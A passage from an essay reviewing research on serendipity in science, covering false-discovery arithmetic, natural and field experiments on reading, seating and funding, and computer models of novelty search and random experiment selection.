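As a hypothetical example, suppose a team makes 1,000 experimental runs, five of which contain a real and unexpected effect. The team notices a real effect 60% of the time. Chance produces something odd enough to flag in 5% of the other 995 runs. The team repeats each flagged run independently. A real effect passes this test 80% of the time, and a false alarm passes 5% of the time.

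| Stage | Real effects | False alarms | Share that is real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged at first | 5 × 0.60 = 3 | 995 × 0.05 = 49.75 | 3 ÷ 52.75 = 6% |
| Passed one rerun | 3 × 0.80 = 2.4 | 49.75 × 0.05 = 2.49 | 2.4 ÷ 4.89 = 49% |
| Passed two reruns | 2.4 × 0.80 = 1.92 | 2.49 × 0.05 = 0.12 | 1.92 ÷ 2.04 = 94% |

At the first stage, someone who dismissed every oddity would be right 94% of the time, almost exactly as Muller said, but would never discover anything. Checking takes about 53 reruns in the first round and five in the second, less than 6% of the original 1,000 runs. Each rerun that an effect passes multiplies the odds that it is real by 16, because a real effect is 16 times as likely to pass as a false alarm (0.80 ÷ 0.05). The team still loses about three of the five real effects, mostly because nobody noticed them at the start.

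This arithmetic works only if the reruns are independent. Suppose five of the false alarms come from a bug in the program that scores the results. Every rerun uses the same program, so these five pass every time instead of 5% of the time. After two reruns there are 1.92 real effects, five errors from the bug and about 0.11 chance results, so only 27% are real. A third rerun lowers the share to 23%, because it removes some real effects but none of the five errors. The team would need a check that could expose the bug, such as rescoring the results with a new program written by someone else.

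The same applies to a wrong explanation. If Rosenberg's team had repeated their original experiment without ever running the control, they would have become more confident that the electric field was responsible.

### Exploring first and testing afterwards

The rate of false discoveries also depends on how widely people search. Zgraggen, Zhao and colleagues (2018), in *Investigating the Effect of the Multiple Comparisons Problem in Visual Analysis*, asked people to explore artificial datasets with charting software and report any insights. Because the researchers had generated the data, they knew which patterns were real. More than 60% of the reported insights were false. Sarma et al. (2024) contrast this with another study, in which people used such software for specific tasks and about 20% of their answers were wrong. The studies differed in other ways too, but we would expect a wider search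 to produce a higher rate of false discoveries.

Asking people to state their expectations first makes them more accurate. In two experiments reported in *Visual Belief Elicitation Reduces the Incidence of False Discovery* (2023), participants who did this before seeing a plot made 21% more correct inferences and 12% fewer false discoveries. But in *Data Prophecy* (Koonchanok, Baser and colleagues, 2021), people who stated their beliefs first looked at fewer charts and made fewer discoveries. This agrees with Yanai and Lercher's result on a different kind of task, which makes their claim more believable than it would be from their 33 students alone.

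Since a stated prediction improves accuracy but discourages exploration, researchers can do the two jobs at different times. Yanai and Lercher call them "night science", which generates ideas, and "day science", which tests them. In practice the sequence has four steps:

1. Explore one set of data freely, and keep a record of what was examined, including the comparisons that showed nothing.
2. Choose a pattern that seems worth the cost of a test, and write down a specific prediction. Fix the measure, the amount of data and the result that would count as failure.
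3. Test the prediction on fresh data. These can come from a new experiment or from a portion of the original data that nobody has looked at.
4. Report the exploration and the test separately, so that readers know which patterns have passed a test.

A pattern found through exploration needs to be tested on new data, because any chance features that produced it will still be in the original dataset. *The garden of forking paths in visualization* (Pu and Kay, 2018) notes that the statistician John Tukey, who championed exploratory analysis, called it "destructively foolish" to treat exploratory findings as confirmed.

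The prediction also has to be specific, because a vague one lets more false alarms pass the rerun. In the example of the 1,000 runs, a false alarm had a 5% chance of passing because the team was looking for the same effect again. If the team instead checked 20 behaviours and accepted the rerun when any of them looked odd, about 64% of false alarms would pass. Even if all three real effects also passed, fewer than 9% of the results that passed would be real, hardly better than the 6% before the rerun.

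When new data are hard to get, researchers can correct statistically for the number of comparisons they made. Zgraggen and colleagues found that this worked about as well as using a separate dataset, provided the correction covered every comparison, including those that led to no insight. People who browse through charts rarely keep such a record, so they would need software or unusual discipline to use this method.

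Yanai and Lercher used their own experiment as an example of the first step. After testing their main hypothesis, they looked through the data for other patterns. Students with a hypothesis seemed more likely to give up early or not attempt the exercise (odds ratio 2.15, p = 0.21, 44 students). They reported this as an idea for another experiment, not as a finding.

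## Natural and field experiments on reading, seating and funding

Experiments on noticing usually last about an hour and use invented problems. To learn what helps scientists over several years, researchers have to study them at work, where causes are hard to separate. For example, scientists who read widely may also be more talented, and laboratories that want to collaborate may ask for rooms near each other. Some researchers have addressed this with natural experiments, such as a new library rule or an asbestos ban. Others have assigned scientists to meetings at random. These studies can distinguish causes from coincidences better than case histories, but they mostly measure joint papers and citations because there is no register of discoveries.

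### A new order on the shelves

Nahm and colleagues used a change in how North American university libraries arranged their journals. Libraries shelved most journals alphabetically by title, whatever their subject, but filed those with an organization's name in the title under that name. The *Journal of the American Medical Association* therefore stood under A, near the *American Midland Naturalist*. Around 1981, most libraries adopted new cataloguing rules that ended this exception, and the journal moved to J. The change affected 601 of 9,750 English-language journals. Readers looking for one of them now found it among different neighbours, determined only by spelling and not by what scientists wanted to read.

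The study covers 523,511 scientists at 115 universities and nearly 2.4 million papers published between 1978 and 1997. Nahm and colleagues first checked that shelf position mattered. For scientists who had cited a moved journal in 1977, they looked at citations to the ten journals on either side of it before and after the move. By 1983 these scientists were less likely to cite the journals closest to its old position and more likely to cite those closest to its new one. In a separate year-by-year analysis, scientists became more likely to cite a journal they had never cited before, by 1 to 5 percentage points over the usual rate of 69%.

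The main aim was to find out whether a prepared mind is an open one or an experienced one. Nahm and colleagues measured both qualities from each scientist's earlier papers:

- *Openness* is the share of a scientist's citations that went to fields other than the one they cited most.
- *Depth of experience* is the share of a scientist's papers that were in the field they published in most.

To measure how innovative a paper was, they used the disruption index, which compares three groups of later papers:

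D = (a − b) / (a + b + c)

Here *a* is the number of later papers that cite the paper but none of its references, *b* is the number that cite both, and *c* is the number that cite its references but not the paper itself. If these numbers are 60, 20 and 20, the index is (60 − 20) / 100 = 0.4. A positive score means most later papers that cite the paper don't also cite its references. Nahm and colleagues called papers with a positive score disruptive and those with a negative score consolidating. About 39% of papers were disruptive.

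On average, the reshelving had no clear effect on how disruptive papers were, but its effect varied among scientists. The table shows how much the gap between the highest and lowest scorers on each quality changed after the reshelving, relative to the average rate.

| Outcome | Most open against least open | Most depth against least depth |
|---|---|---|
| Cited a journal that had moved | +6.3% | No clear change |
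| Cited an unfamiliar journal | +3.2% | −2.3% |
| Cited a familiar journal | −6.9% | +2.6% |
| Published a disruptive paper | +8.0% | No clear change |
| Published a consolidating paper | −4.1% | +2.5% |

Nahm and colleagues conclude that a prepared mind is an open one, but the effect is small. The 8% compares the most open scientists with the least open, and amounts to about 3 percentage points on a base of 39%. For two scientists one standard deviation apart in openness, the gap changed by less than one point. The estimates also suggest that the most open scientists gained about two points while the least open lost about one, so shuffling the shelves may have changed who wrote disruptive papers more than how many were written.

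### Problems with the reshelving study

The design compares scientists whose libraries had changed with scientists whose libraries had not yet changed. This works best when libraries change at many different times. But in the data, 101 of the 115 libraries changed in 1981, and Nahm and colleagues assumed that date for 70 of them because they could not find the actual one. The result therefore depends heavily on how the gap between open and less open scientists differed before and after that year. If something else began to favor open scientists in the early 1980s, such as the growth of interdisciplinary fields, it would look like an effect of the shelves. The study's adjustment for calendar year would not correct for this, because it removes only changes that affected all scientists alike.

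Two checks make this less worrying. The result was almost the same when Nahm and colleagues left out the libraries with assumed dates. They also report a similar result for ten libraries that changed in 1980, 1984, 1988 or 1989. These ten are the most informative because they did not change with the majority, but seven of them changed only a year before it.

It is also unclear how the shelves could have produced the gain. If they worked by exposing scientists to unfamiliar journals, open scientists should have cited more of those journals and then written more disruptive papers. In single-author papers, where only one person's reading could matter, open scientists' work did become more disruptive, but they became no more likely to cite unfamiliar journals. And when Nahm and colleagues counted how many moved journals a paper cited, instead of checking whether it cited any, they found no clear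 increase for open scientists.

The measure of depth is probably the weakest part of the study. A scientist with only one earlier paper gets the maximum score, because all of their work is in one field. Scientists who scored high on depth tended to have published less (a correlation of −0.41). Nahm and colleagues adjusted for the number of papers, but the measure still seems closer to narrowness than to experience. It is also nearly the reverse of openness (a correlation of −0.67). They also treated a longer career as a sign of less openness, and found that younger scientists gained slightly more from the reshelving. Career length is a more natural measure of experience than of openness, so this is perhaps better evidence against the value of experience than their main result. The effect is small, though, with a difference of 30 years corresponding to only about one percentage point.

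The four researchers did not test whether being both open and experienced helps, although about 27% of their observations were above the median on both measures. One of them, Russell Funk, told The Scientist that a prepared mind has both qualities.

The reshelving changed which journals scientists were likely to come across, and Nahm and colleagues measured only citation patterns. Their study is therefore evidence about who uses unfamiliar reading. They could not observe whether people who read widely also notice odd results in their own data.

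### Moving laboratories in Paris

Where scientists sit affects whom they meet. The economist Robert Solow said that the location of his office, and his resulting friendship with Paul Samuelson, turned him from statistics towards economics. But people often choose their neighbours, and may do so because they already want to work with them, so it is hard to tell from such stories whether proximity causes collaboration.

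Catalini (2018), in *Microgeography and the Direction of Inventive Activity*, studied laboratory relocations at the Jussieu campus in Paris, which housed a large science university and was full of asbestos. The French government banned asbestos from public buildings after a June 1996 report on how it causes cancer. From 1997, a separate public body cleaned the campus section by section and relocated the laboratories in five waves over 17 years. Laboratories often had to move at short notice and had little influence over where they went.

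Before the moves, laboratories in the same building were 2.75 times as likely to collaborate as those in different buildings. During the moves they were only 1.14 times as likely, a difference that could have been chance. This suggests that much of the usual link between proximity and collaboration comes from laboratories settling near groups they already wanted to work with.

To measure the effect of proximity itself, Catalini followed the same pairs of laboratories before and after a move, using the campus's 39,527 papers from 1980 to 2010. During the clean-up, 383 pairs became neighbours, which made a pair 3.5 times more likely to publish together in a given year. The increase appeared only two or more years after the move. If the laboratories had arranged the moves in order to collaborate, it would have started beforehand.

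The multiple is large because collaboration was rare to begin with. Only 0.4% of pairs published together in an average year, and becoming neighbours added about 1.5 percentage points. If all 383 pairs had been neighbours at once, about six more pairs would have published together each year.

Proximity might help people find collaborators, or it might make working together easier once they have. To distinguish these explanations, Catalini studied 248 pairs that the moves separated. If proximity mainly makes the work easier, separation should reduce collaboration, but if the difficult part is finding a partner, pairs who have met should be able to continue at a distance. He found no significant effect of separation and concluded that finding a partner matters more. The evidence is weak because the estimates are imprecise and his methods disagree. One gives a small increase after separation,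 and another implies about a third fewer joint papers.

He also expected proximity to help most when two laboratories worked on different subjects, since they would be unlikely to meet at conferences. Among pairs whose papers shared few keywords, becoming neighbours raised the chance of collaboration by 1.8 points, compared with 0.6 points among more similar pairs. The difference fits his prediction but could easily be due to chance.

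The moves also seem to have changed what laboratories worked on and how often their joint papers were cited. New neighbours gradually came to cite more of the same literature, even in papers they wrote separately, while separated pairs came to cite less of the same literature. Papers that new neighbours wrote together were 1.36 times as likely to be in the most cited quarter for their field and year. New neighbours also produced more papers in the least cited quarter, although that increase was less certain. Catalini's explanation is that proximity makes joint work easier, so people attempt weaker ideas but also put more effort into good ones.

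The campus as a whole did not necessarily become more collaborative. While a laboratory was away from its original location, its collaboration with other laboratories fell by about two percentage points as a share of its work within the university. Joint work with new neighbours increased, but joint work with everyone else fell by more than twice as much. Rearranging offices may therefore do more to change who works together than to increase the total amount of collaboration.

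### Ninety minutes in the same room

Conferences are a cheaper way to bring people together. In 2013 the cell biologist William Earnshaw happened to attend a talk by Job Dekker and Leonid Mirny about chromosomes, and realized his laboratory could help improve their computer models. He spoke to them afterwards, and the collaboration led to a paper in *Science* in 2018. Lane, Ganguli and colleagues (2020) tell this story in *Engineering serendipity* before asking how often such meetings lead to anything.

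In early 2012 Harvard Medical School invited its researchers to apply for $50,000 grants to find new medical uses for advanced imaging. Applicants had to attend one of three evening events. The organizers randomly assigned 402 people to an evening and to one of four rooms, where they presented posters to one another in two 45-minute sessions. Afterwards everyone received a booklet with all the posters and contact details, so they all had the same written information, but only people in the same room had a chance to talk during the sessions.

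*A Field Experiment on Search Costs and the Formation of Scientific Collaborations* (Boudreau et al., 2017) looked at who then applied for the grants together. Catalini reports that sharing a room made two people 75% more likely to do so. Joint applications were still very rare, at about two in every 1,000 pairs in Lane and colleagues' data.

Lane and colleagues followed up the same experiment using papers published from 2013 to 2018. They had data on 306 of the participants, who formed 15,817 pairs that attended on the same evening. Sharing a room had no average effect on how many papers a pair wrote together, but the results were more complicated when they divided the pairs by how closely their clinical fields matched.

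| Overlap in clinical field | Share of pairs | Change in joint papers per pair from sharing a room |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.5% | +0.01 |
| Partial | 1.9% | +0.20 |
| Complete | 12.6% | −0.13 |

Lane and colleagues' main finding is that talking to someone with partly overlapping interests led to 1.2 more joint papers. This is larger than the 0.20 in the table because most people in the same room never spoke. Electronic badges recorded who stood face to face for at least a minute, and sharing a room raised the chance of such an encounter by only about 13 percentage points. Lane and colleagues assumed that a shared room could affect later papers only through talking, so their method in effect divides the effect of the room by 0.13.

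The 95% confidence interval around the 1.2 estimate runs from −0.2 to 2.6, so the data are compatible with no effect. About 300 pairs had partial overlap, and roughly 80 of those shared a room. Lane and colleagues also tested three outcomes against two kinds of similarity, which raises the risk of a false positive. It is plausible that people learn most from someone whose knowledge partly overlaps with their own, but this experiment is not strong evidence for it.

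The other outcomes fit the same idea, with similar reservations. Among pairs with a moderate number of research keywords in common, those who had talked adopted more of each other's keywords. The share of later keywords that came from the other person rose from 4.1% to 7.7%, or about six keywords per scientist, which is roughly the number the database assigns to one paper.

People in the same clinical field cited each other less after talking, which Lane and colleagues attribute to competition. They write that such pairs cited each other "between three and seven times less", but these figures are differences in citation counts, not ratios. Their model also predicts −2.2 citations for same-field pairs who had talked, which is impossible, so the size of the effect is unreliable even if its direction is right.

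The Harvard study has the cleanest design of these studies because it used random assignment, but its results are modest. Ninety minutes together led to some grant applications, but the average pair did not write more papers. In Paris, where neighbours had years to run into each other, collaboration increased. A single event may be too short to increase collaboration as a shared building does, though the two settings also differ in many other ways. Neither study measured whether the joint work included anything unexpected.

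### Outsiders and surprising combinations

If scientists benefit from meeting people in other fields, papers that bring distant fields together should do unusually well. Shi and Evans (2019) tested this in *Science and Technology Advance through Surprise*, using nearly 20 million biomedical papers, about 540,000 physics papers and 6.5 million US patents. Their study covers much more of science than the others, but it was not an experiment, since nobody changed the scientists' circumstances.

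Shi and Evans treated each paper as a combination of keywords. Their model used earlier papers to work out which keywords tend to belong together, by placing each one on a number of hidden dimensions. It then gave each paper a novelty score:

novelty = −log Σ_d Π_i θ_id

Here θ_id is the probability that keyword *i* belongs to dimension *d*. For each dimension, the formula multiplies these probabilities for all the paper's keywords. It then adds up the products and takes the negative logarithm, so an unlikely combination of keywords gets a high score.

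As a made-up example, suppose there are two dimensions, and keyword A belongs to them with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1. Keyword B has probabilities 0.8 and 0.2, and keyword C has 0.1 and 0.9. A paper that combines A and B gets 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74, and a novelty of 0.30. A paper that combines A and C gets 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.18, and a novelty of 1.71.

Most science was easy to predict. The model was shown two combinations of keywords, one from a paper published the following year and one random, and it identified the real one at least 95% of the time. Shi and Evans then used the same method to score the journals each paper cited. They called a paper a hit if it was among the 10% most cited of its year.

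In biomedicine, papers with the most surprising keywords were twice as likely as a random paper to be hits, and those that cited the most surprising mixture of journals were four times as likely. Papers with both were five times as likely, a nearly 50% chance. Nobel Prize-winning papers had very surprising keywords but cited a less surprising mixture of journals than average. Shi and Evans suspect that prize committees undervalue work that crosses the boundaries between fields.

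They also compared three ways in which a paper's authors could be unusual. One author might have published in an odd mixture of fields, a team might contain people from different fields, or the authors might publish in a journal far from their previous work. The third was the best predictor of hits. Papers whose authors had gone furthest from their own fields were 3.5 times as likely as a random paper to be hits. The result was similar in physics, but not for patents.

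The outsider benefit that Shi and Evans report seems to conflict with Dunbar's laboratory observations, in which useful analogies came from the same organism or a related one. Both can be right, because Dunbar recorded ordinary reasoning in a few meetings, while Shi and Evans looked for rare successes among millions of papers. But Shi and Evans's figures probably overstate the benefit. A physicist who sends a paper to a biology journal has to convince editors and reviewers from another field, and the data include only the papers that succeed, a form of hindsight selection that a large sample doesn't remove. If nine out of ten such attempts fail, the published papers could be excellent even though most attempts were a waste of time.

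Shi and Evans also use "surprise" in a different sense, measuring how improbable a combination was given earlier papers. A team can plan an improbable combination from the start. The outcomes are citations and prizes, so the study shows that unusual work attracts attention when published, but not whether anyone discovered something they were not looking for.

### Money that tolerates failure

An outsider's project will often fail, so scientists may attempt one only if their funder can accept failure. A funder can do so whether its calls are targeted or open, since a call can specify the subject and still leave room for risky methods.

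*Incentives and creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2011) compared two ways of funding American life scientists. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute, a private charity, appoints scientists for five years at a time and lets them change direction. Its first review is fairly lenient, and scientists who lose their appointment get money to wind down. A standard NIH grant pays for a specific project, usually for three to five years, and a scientist whose project fails may find it hard to get another.

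The institute chooses people who are already very successful, so ordinary NIH grantees would be a poor comparison group. Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso instead compared its appointees with NIH-funded scientists who had won prestigious prizes for young researchers, and gave more weight to those whose records most resembled the appointees'.

Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso estimated that the institute's support led scientists to publish 39% more papers overall and 96% more papers in the top 1% by citations. Appointees also published 35% more flops, meaning papers that were cited less than their own least cited paper from before the appointment. The researchers see this as a sign that appointees took more risks, because a group that was simply more talented should have had more hits without more failures.

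The rise in flops is weaker evidence of risk-taking than it appears. Someone who publishes 39% more papers should have about 39% more flops even without taking extra risks, and the increase was 35%, so the share of papers that flopped hardly changed. The more striking result is that the share that were hits rose by about 40% (1.96 ÷ 1.39 = 1.41). Greater freedom could explain this, but the institute also gives its scientists generous funding and prestige, and it may be good at spotting promise before it shows in a publication record. The comparison supports the whole package over an ordinary grant, but it doesn't show how much the tolerance of failure contributed.

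### Whether grant reviewers punish risk

Even if the institute encourages risk, the NIH may not discourage it, though many scientists believe it does. In a survey of researchers funded by Fast Grants, a programme set up to fund science quickly during the Covid-19 pandemic, 78% said they would change their research programme significantly if funders' demands did not constrain them. Azoulay and Greenblatt (2025), in *Does Peer Review Penalize Scientific Risk Taking?*, looked for evidence in the NIH's decisions.

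Applications that the NIH rejects are not public, so Azoulay and Greenblatt studied renewals. A scientist whose grant is ending can apply to continue it, and expert reviewers judge the application. The study covers 103,164 funding periods between 1980 and 2015, 45% of which led to a renewal. Azoulay and Greenblatt measured risk in four ways from the papers each grant had produced, and adjusted for factors including the scientist's age, record and institution.

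| What made a grant risky | Difference in renewal rate between the riskiest and safest tenths |
|---|---|
| A wide gap between its most and least cited papers | −9.5 points |
| At least one paper with a high disruption score | −11.1 points |
| Many pairs of keywords that were new to the scientist | −6.9 points |
| Many pairs of keywords that no other grant holder in the area was using | −4.0 points |

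The NIH renewed riskier grants less often on all four measures of risk. The measures have different flaws, so their agreement is reassuring. The one exception was that grants with the very highest disruption scores were renewed more often than those with high scores.

Novel grants, by contrast, meaning those that used combinations of keywords new to the whole of biomedicine, had a better chance of renewal. Azoulay and Greenblatt argue that people often confuse novelty with risk, and they illustrate the difference with two discoveries. Marshall and Warren's claim that a bacterium causes ulcers was novel, but the experiments to test it were fairly simple. Folkman's work on how tumours grow blood vessels was risky because it was technically difficult and its value was so uncertain that few others would build on it. On this evidence, NIH reviewers like new ideas as long as they look likely to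 work.

The penalty reviewers impose for changing direction is particularly relevant to serendipity, because following up a surprise often means leaving one's own subject. Azoulay and Greenblatt found that the penalty was about the same even when the scientist had announced a new direction in the original application and the NIH had approved it.

Reviewers may have had good reasons for some of these decisions. A grant that produced one excellent paper and one that nobody cited counts as risky on the first measure, but reviewers may have been unimpressed by the weaker paper. A scientist who changes direction may be worse at the new subject. Some scientists may not have applied for renewal, although the renewal rate in 2015 was close to the success rate among applicants, which suggests that most did. Azoulay and Greenblatt accept that their results are associations and do not prove that risk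 caused the lower renewal rates.

To find out whether the penalty was excessive, they compared the outcomes of grants that the NIH renewed. Patents cited papers from the riskier grants more often, as we would expect if reviewers had held those grants to a higher standard. But this compares averages, and a few spectacular successes could raise the average for risky grants even if the ones that barely won renewal were no better than safe ones. Stronger evidence is that the penalty tended to be larger for new investigators and in novel areas, where reviewers have the least basis for predicting failure, although some of these estimates are imprecise.

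The NIH also has separate programmes for risky research, but in 2021 they made up only 1.4% of comparable awards. Most scientists who want to use NIH money to follow up an odd result therefore have to justify the work to ordinary reviewers.

### Team size and the disruption index

Funders also influence the size of research teams. Wu, Wang and Evans (2019), in *Large teams develop and small teams disrupt science and technology*, applied the disruption index to more than 65 million papers, patents and software projects from 1954 to 2014. They found that disruption fell steadily as teams grew, with papers dropping 70 percentiles in disruption between teams of one and teams of 50. They concluded that small teams tend to open new directions, that large teams tend to develop existing ones, and that science needs both.

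Nobody assigned scientists to teams of different sizes, so the projects themselves may explain some of the difference. A particle detector or a large clinical trial needs many people and usually tests an idea that already exists. Splitting such a team into small groups would not make its work more original.

A more serious criticism is that the index depends on how many references a paper has. The more it has, the more likely it is that someone who cites the paper will also cite at least one of them, which lowers the score. A paper with no recorded references gets the maximum score of 1 as soon as anybody cites it, because the database can't count later citations to its references. Petersen, Arroyave and Pammolli (2024), in *The disruption index is biased by citation inflation*, showed that longer reference lists push the index towards zero, and argued that this explains an apparent decline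 in disruptive science.

Large teams tend to write papers with more references, so the same problem affects comparisons of team size. Nahm and colleagues adjusted for both. In their data, the disruption index had a correlation of −0.69 with the number of references and −0.15 with team size. After adjustment, going from one author to ten lowered the index by only about 0.01, on a scale from −1 to 1. It lowered the chance that a paper was disruptive by about 4 percentage points and raised the chance that it was consolidating by about 11.

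Some link with team size therefore remains, but it is much weaker than the drop of 70 percentiles suggests. The adjustment may also remove part of a real effect. Large teams may have longer reference lists because they build more closely on earlier work, which is what Wu, Wang and Evans wanted to measure.

The problem also affects the reshelving study, which used the same index. Doubling the number of references lowered a paper's chance of counting as disruptive by about 15 points, while the gap between the most and least open scientists changed by about 3 points. Nahm and colleagues adjusted for references, but even a slightly inaccurate adjustment could create or hide an effect that small. A test that did not depend on citations, such as having experts judge a sample of the papers without knowing who wrote them, would be more convincing.

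## Computer models of undirected search

A computer model can repeat one search many times, with and without a goal, while everything else stays the same. Nobody can rerun the discovery of penicillin with a different goal, and even the natural experiments couldn't show what the same scientists would have found if they had been looking for something else. A model also records every failure, which avoids hindsight selection. But its builders decide what there is to find and how much effort each attempt takes, and these choices can determine which strategy does best.

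### Rewarding novelty in a maze

The best-known comparison, Lehman and Stanley's *Abandoning Objectives* (2011), used simulated robots that had to cross a maze. A small neural network steered each robot, and an evolutionary algorithm improved the networks by copying the highest-scoring ones and making small random changes to the copies.

The obvious score is how close a robot gets to the goal. But the mazes had dead ends near the goal, so a robot stuck in one scored well. A robot that started along the correct route, which first led away from the goal, scored badly and was unlikely to leave any descendants. Lehman and Stanley call such problems "deceptive". Their alternative, novelty search, works as follows:

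1. Run each robot for a fixed time and record where it stops.
2. Find the *k* nearest stopping points of other robots, including an archive of earlier robots that were novel in their time.
3. Average the squared distances to those points: novelty = (d₁² + … + d_k²) / k.
4. Copy the robots with the highest novelty, change the copies at random and repeat.
5. Stop if a robot happens to finish within five units of the goal.

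For example, if *k* is 2, a robot that stops 3 and 4 units from its two nearest neighbours scores (9 + 16) / 2 = 12.5. One that stops 1 and 2 units away scores 2.5, even if it is closer to the goal.

Lehman and Stanley compared this with rewarding closeness to the goal and, in the two enclosed mazes, with choosing robots at random.

| Maze | Novelty rewarded | Closeness rewarded | Random choice |
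|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | Solved in 40 of 40 runs | 40 of 40 | 21 of 40 |
| Hard | 39 of 40 | 3 of 40 | 4 of 40 |
| Hard, with two outer walls removed | 5 of 100 | 2 of 100 | Not tested |

Novelty search tested about 18,000 robots on average before solving the medium maze, while goal-directed search tested about 56,000. In the hard maze, rewarding robots for getting close to the goal worked no better than selecting them at random.

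Novelty search had a smaller advantage over goal-directed search in evolving a two-legged robot to walk. Early robots fell over, and a score for distance can favor those that fall the furthest, which probably doesn't lead to walking. Novelty search rewarded new ways of falling until the only way to do something new was to stay upright. The best robot from each run walked 4.0 metres on average, compared with 2.9 metres for goal-directed search.

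### The argument against objectives

Lehman and Stanley drew a general lesson from these results: "To achieve your highest goals, you must be willing to abandon them." They compare a deceptive problem to a Chinese finger trap, which tightens when you pull your fingers apart and loosens when you push them together. Someone who judged each move by how far apart the fingers were would never escape. In *Novelty Search and the Problem with Objectives*, they add that the more ambitious an objective is, the less useful a measure of progress towards it is for deciding what to do next. They later expanded the argument into a popular book, *Why Greatness Cannot Be Planned* (2015).

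The hard maze shows that this can happen, but Lehman and Stanley designed it to be deceptive, and not all large searches are. In *Individual and collective human intelligence in drug design*, participants started from a single carbon atom and tried to draw a hidden target molecule, guided only by a score for how similar their latest drawing was to the target. Individuals found the target in one of five tasks and groups found it in all five, despite the vast number of possible molecules. Aiming directly at a difficult goal can therefore work if the score is informative. However, the organizers could provide such a score only because they already knew the target, whereas a scientist does not know the answer in advance.

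The most important assumption for novelty search is that the space to explore is limited, as the third row of the table shows. With the outer walls in place, a robot soon runs out of easy new places to stop and has to learn to get around obstacles. Without them, it can always stop somewhere new by wandering a little further into the empty space outside, and novelty search did not do significantly better than goal-directed search. A chemist who wanted only novelty would have a similar problem, because there is always another slightly different mixture to make.

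Lehman and Stanley also used their knowledge of the problem when they chose to compare robots by where they stopped. Novelty search solved the hard maze in 11 of 40 runs when they compared robots only by distance from the goal, which could make two robots on opposite sides of it look identical. In research, someone similarly has to decide which differences between results count as interesting.

The maze program also recognizes success automatically, because it checks every robot against the goal. It therefore leaves out failures like that of Kellner, who saw the same floppy ears as Thomas but did not learn what caused them. Woolley and Stanley partly addressed this by having a person watch the robots' behaviour and select whatever seemed interesting, while novelty search supplied new variations. But the maze still had a known goal. In Yaqub's terms, novelty search models Mertonian serendipity,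 in which a researcher reaches a planned goal by an unplanned route. It provides little evidence about discoveries that solve a different problem.

Lehman and Stanley warned against concluding that novelty search is "better" than goal-directed search. Novelty search doesn't select for better versions of a solution once it has found one, so they suggested using an objective for that stage. Much of the later work combines the two approaches. A replication of the maze experiment found that novelty alone produced a solution fastest, while novelty combined with the goal produced more exact solutions. "Quality-diversity" algorithms keep a collection of different behaviours and look for the best version of each. Researchers have also solved deceptive problems without rewarding novelty, by splitting one objective into several. This work shows that relying on a single measure of progress is risky,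 but not that ambitious goals are best abandoned.

### Choosing experiments at random

Unlike a robot in a maze, a scientist usually has a theory and uses it to choose the next experiment. Dubova, Moskvichev and Zollman, in *Against theory-motivated experimentation in science*, modeled a small scientific community to test whether choosing experiments this way helps. The simulated scientists had to explain a set of artificial data with several clusters. Each was a neural network that collected data, compressed them into a simpler description that served as its theory, and learned from the others.

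Some of the scientists chose experiments to try to confirm their theory, some to try to falsify it, and some to test cases where two theories made different predictions. Others chose experiments at random. Dubova and colleagues then measured how well each scientist's theory described both the data that scientist had collected and the whole artificial world.

The simulated scientists who chose experiments at random developed the best theories. Those who let a theory guide them explained their own data well but misrepresented the rest of the world, so they would have thought they were succeeding. Dubova says in the Santa Fe Institute's *Reassessing the scientific method* that people are traditionally taught to use experiments to confirm, falsify or decide between theories.

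In *An Evaluation of Experimental Sampling Strategies for Autonomous Empirical Research* (2023), Musslick, Hewson and colleagues tested the claim in a more realistic setting. They replaced the artificial clusters with four established models of how people think, and the neural networks with logistic regression, a standard statistical method. Each simulation started with ten experiments and added ten more in each of 50 rounds. The table, calculated from their results, shows how much larger or smaller each strategy's final prediction error was than that of random choice. A dash means no statistically significant difference.

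| Which experiments the program chose | Sorting objects | Choosing between gambles | Naming ink colours | Switching tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Those least like earlier ones | – | – | – | – |
| Those the theory was least sure about | – | – | +3% | – |
| Those on which two theories disagreed most | +39% | +1% | +4% | +37% |
| Those where it expected the theory to be most wrong | +25% | −2% | +4% | +23% |

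Choosing experiments at random was hard to beat, though falsification did slightly better on the gambles. Choosing the experiments least like earlier ones did about as well as random choice, which suggests that covering a wide range of experiments may matter more than randomness itself.

Musslick and colleagues also think breadth is the explanation, but that would require more varied results to go with smaller errors, and they report the opposite, a correlation of 0.51 between the variance of the results a program had collected and its final error. The correlation is probably positive because they pooled the four tasks, and the tasks with the most variable results also had the largest errors. Their plots of the chosen experiments are better evidence, since they show that the strategies based on falsification and disagreement concentrated on a small part of the available range.

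### When theory-led experiments do better

The falsification strategy, which resembles a scientist chasing anomalies, did poorly in Musslick and colleagues' simulations. This shows that anomalies make a poor sample for fitting an existing theory, but leaves open whether they are useful for replacing it. The programs could only adjust the numbers in a theory whose form was already fixed. They couldn't respond to an odd result by inventing a new kind of theory, as Meitner and Frisch did when they realized that a uranium nucleus had split. Musslick and colleagues acknowledge that they left out this step, which they call the most challenging part of discovering a theory.

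Random choice also depends on having a limited list of experiments that are all worth doing. If 100 experiments out of 1,000 would reveal something useful, a scientist who runs 100 at random can expect about ten useful results. If the list has a million experiments but still only 100 useful ones, running 100 at random yields 0.01 useful results on average, so the scientist will almost certainly find nothing. Narrowing the second list to the first takes some knowledge of the subject.

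In *How much should theories guide learning through experiments?* (2022), the computer scientist Jessica Hullman imagines a researcher who studies how well people read charts and who puts aside all hunches, choosing the types of chart, the task and the data at random. Even this researcher has to draw from a list of charts and tasks that somebody thought worth including. This is close to Felin and colleagues' point that people can't collect data without some expectation of what matters.

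The result can also reverse when the aim changes. Dubova and colleagues rewarded an accurate description of a whole world, but a medical researcher may want only the best treatment. In *Search Algorithms as a Framework*, Calzolari, Bruschi and colleagues (2008) simulated a search for the best combination of six to nine interventions that affect cell death. Algorithms that used earlier results to choose the next combination found the best one in 80–90% of tests, compared with 15–30% for a random search of equivalent size. They also beat random search in laboratory experiments on drug combinations that selectively kill cancer cells.

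Guided choice also did better when the aim was to work out which variables in a system cause which. In simulations from *Experiment Selection in Meta-Analytic Piecemeal Causal Discovery*, each result ruled out some of the possible causal diagrams. Simple rules for choosing the next experiment avoided redundant tests and saved considerable work compared with random choice. So random experiments seem most useful when researchers want a broad picture and have little reason to trust their current theory. They are a poor way to find one rare thing or to distinguish between a few well-defined possibilities.

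### Collective discovery in chemistry

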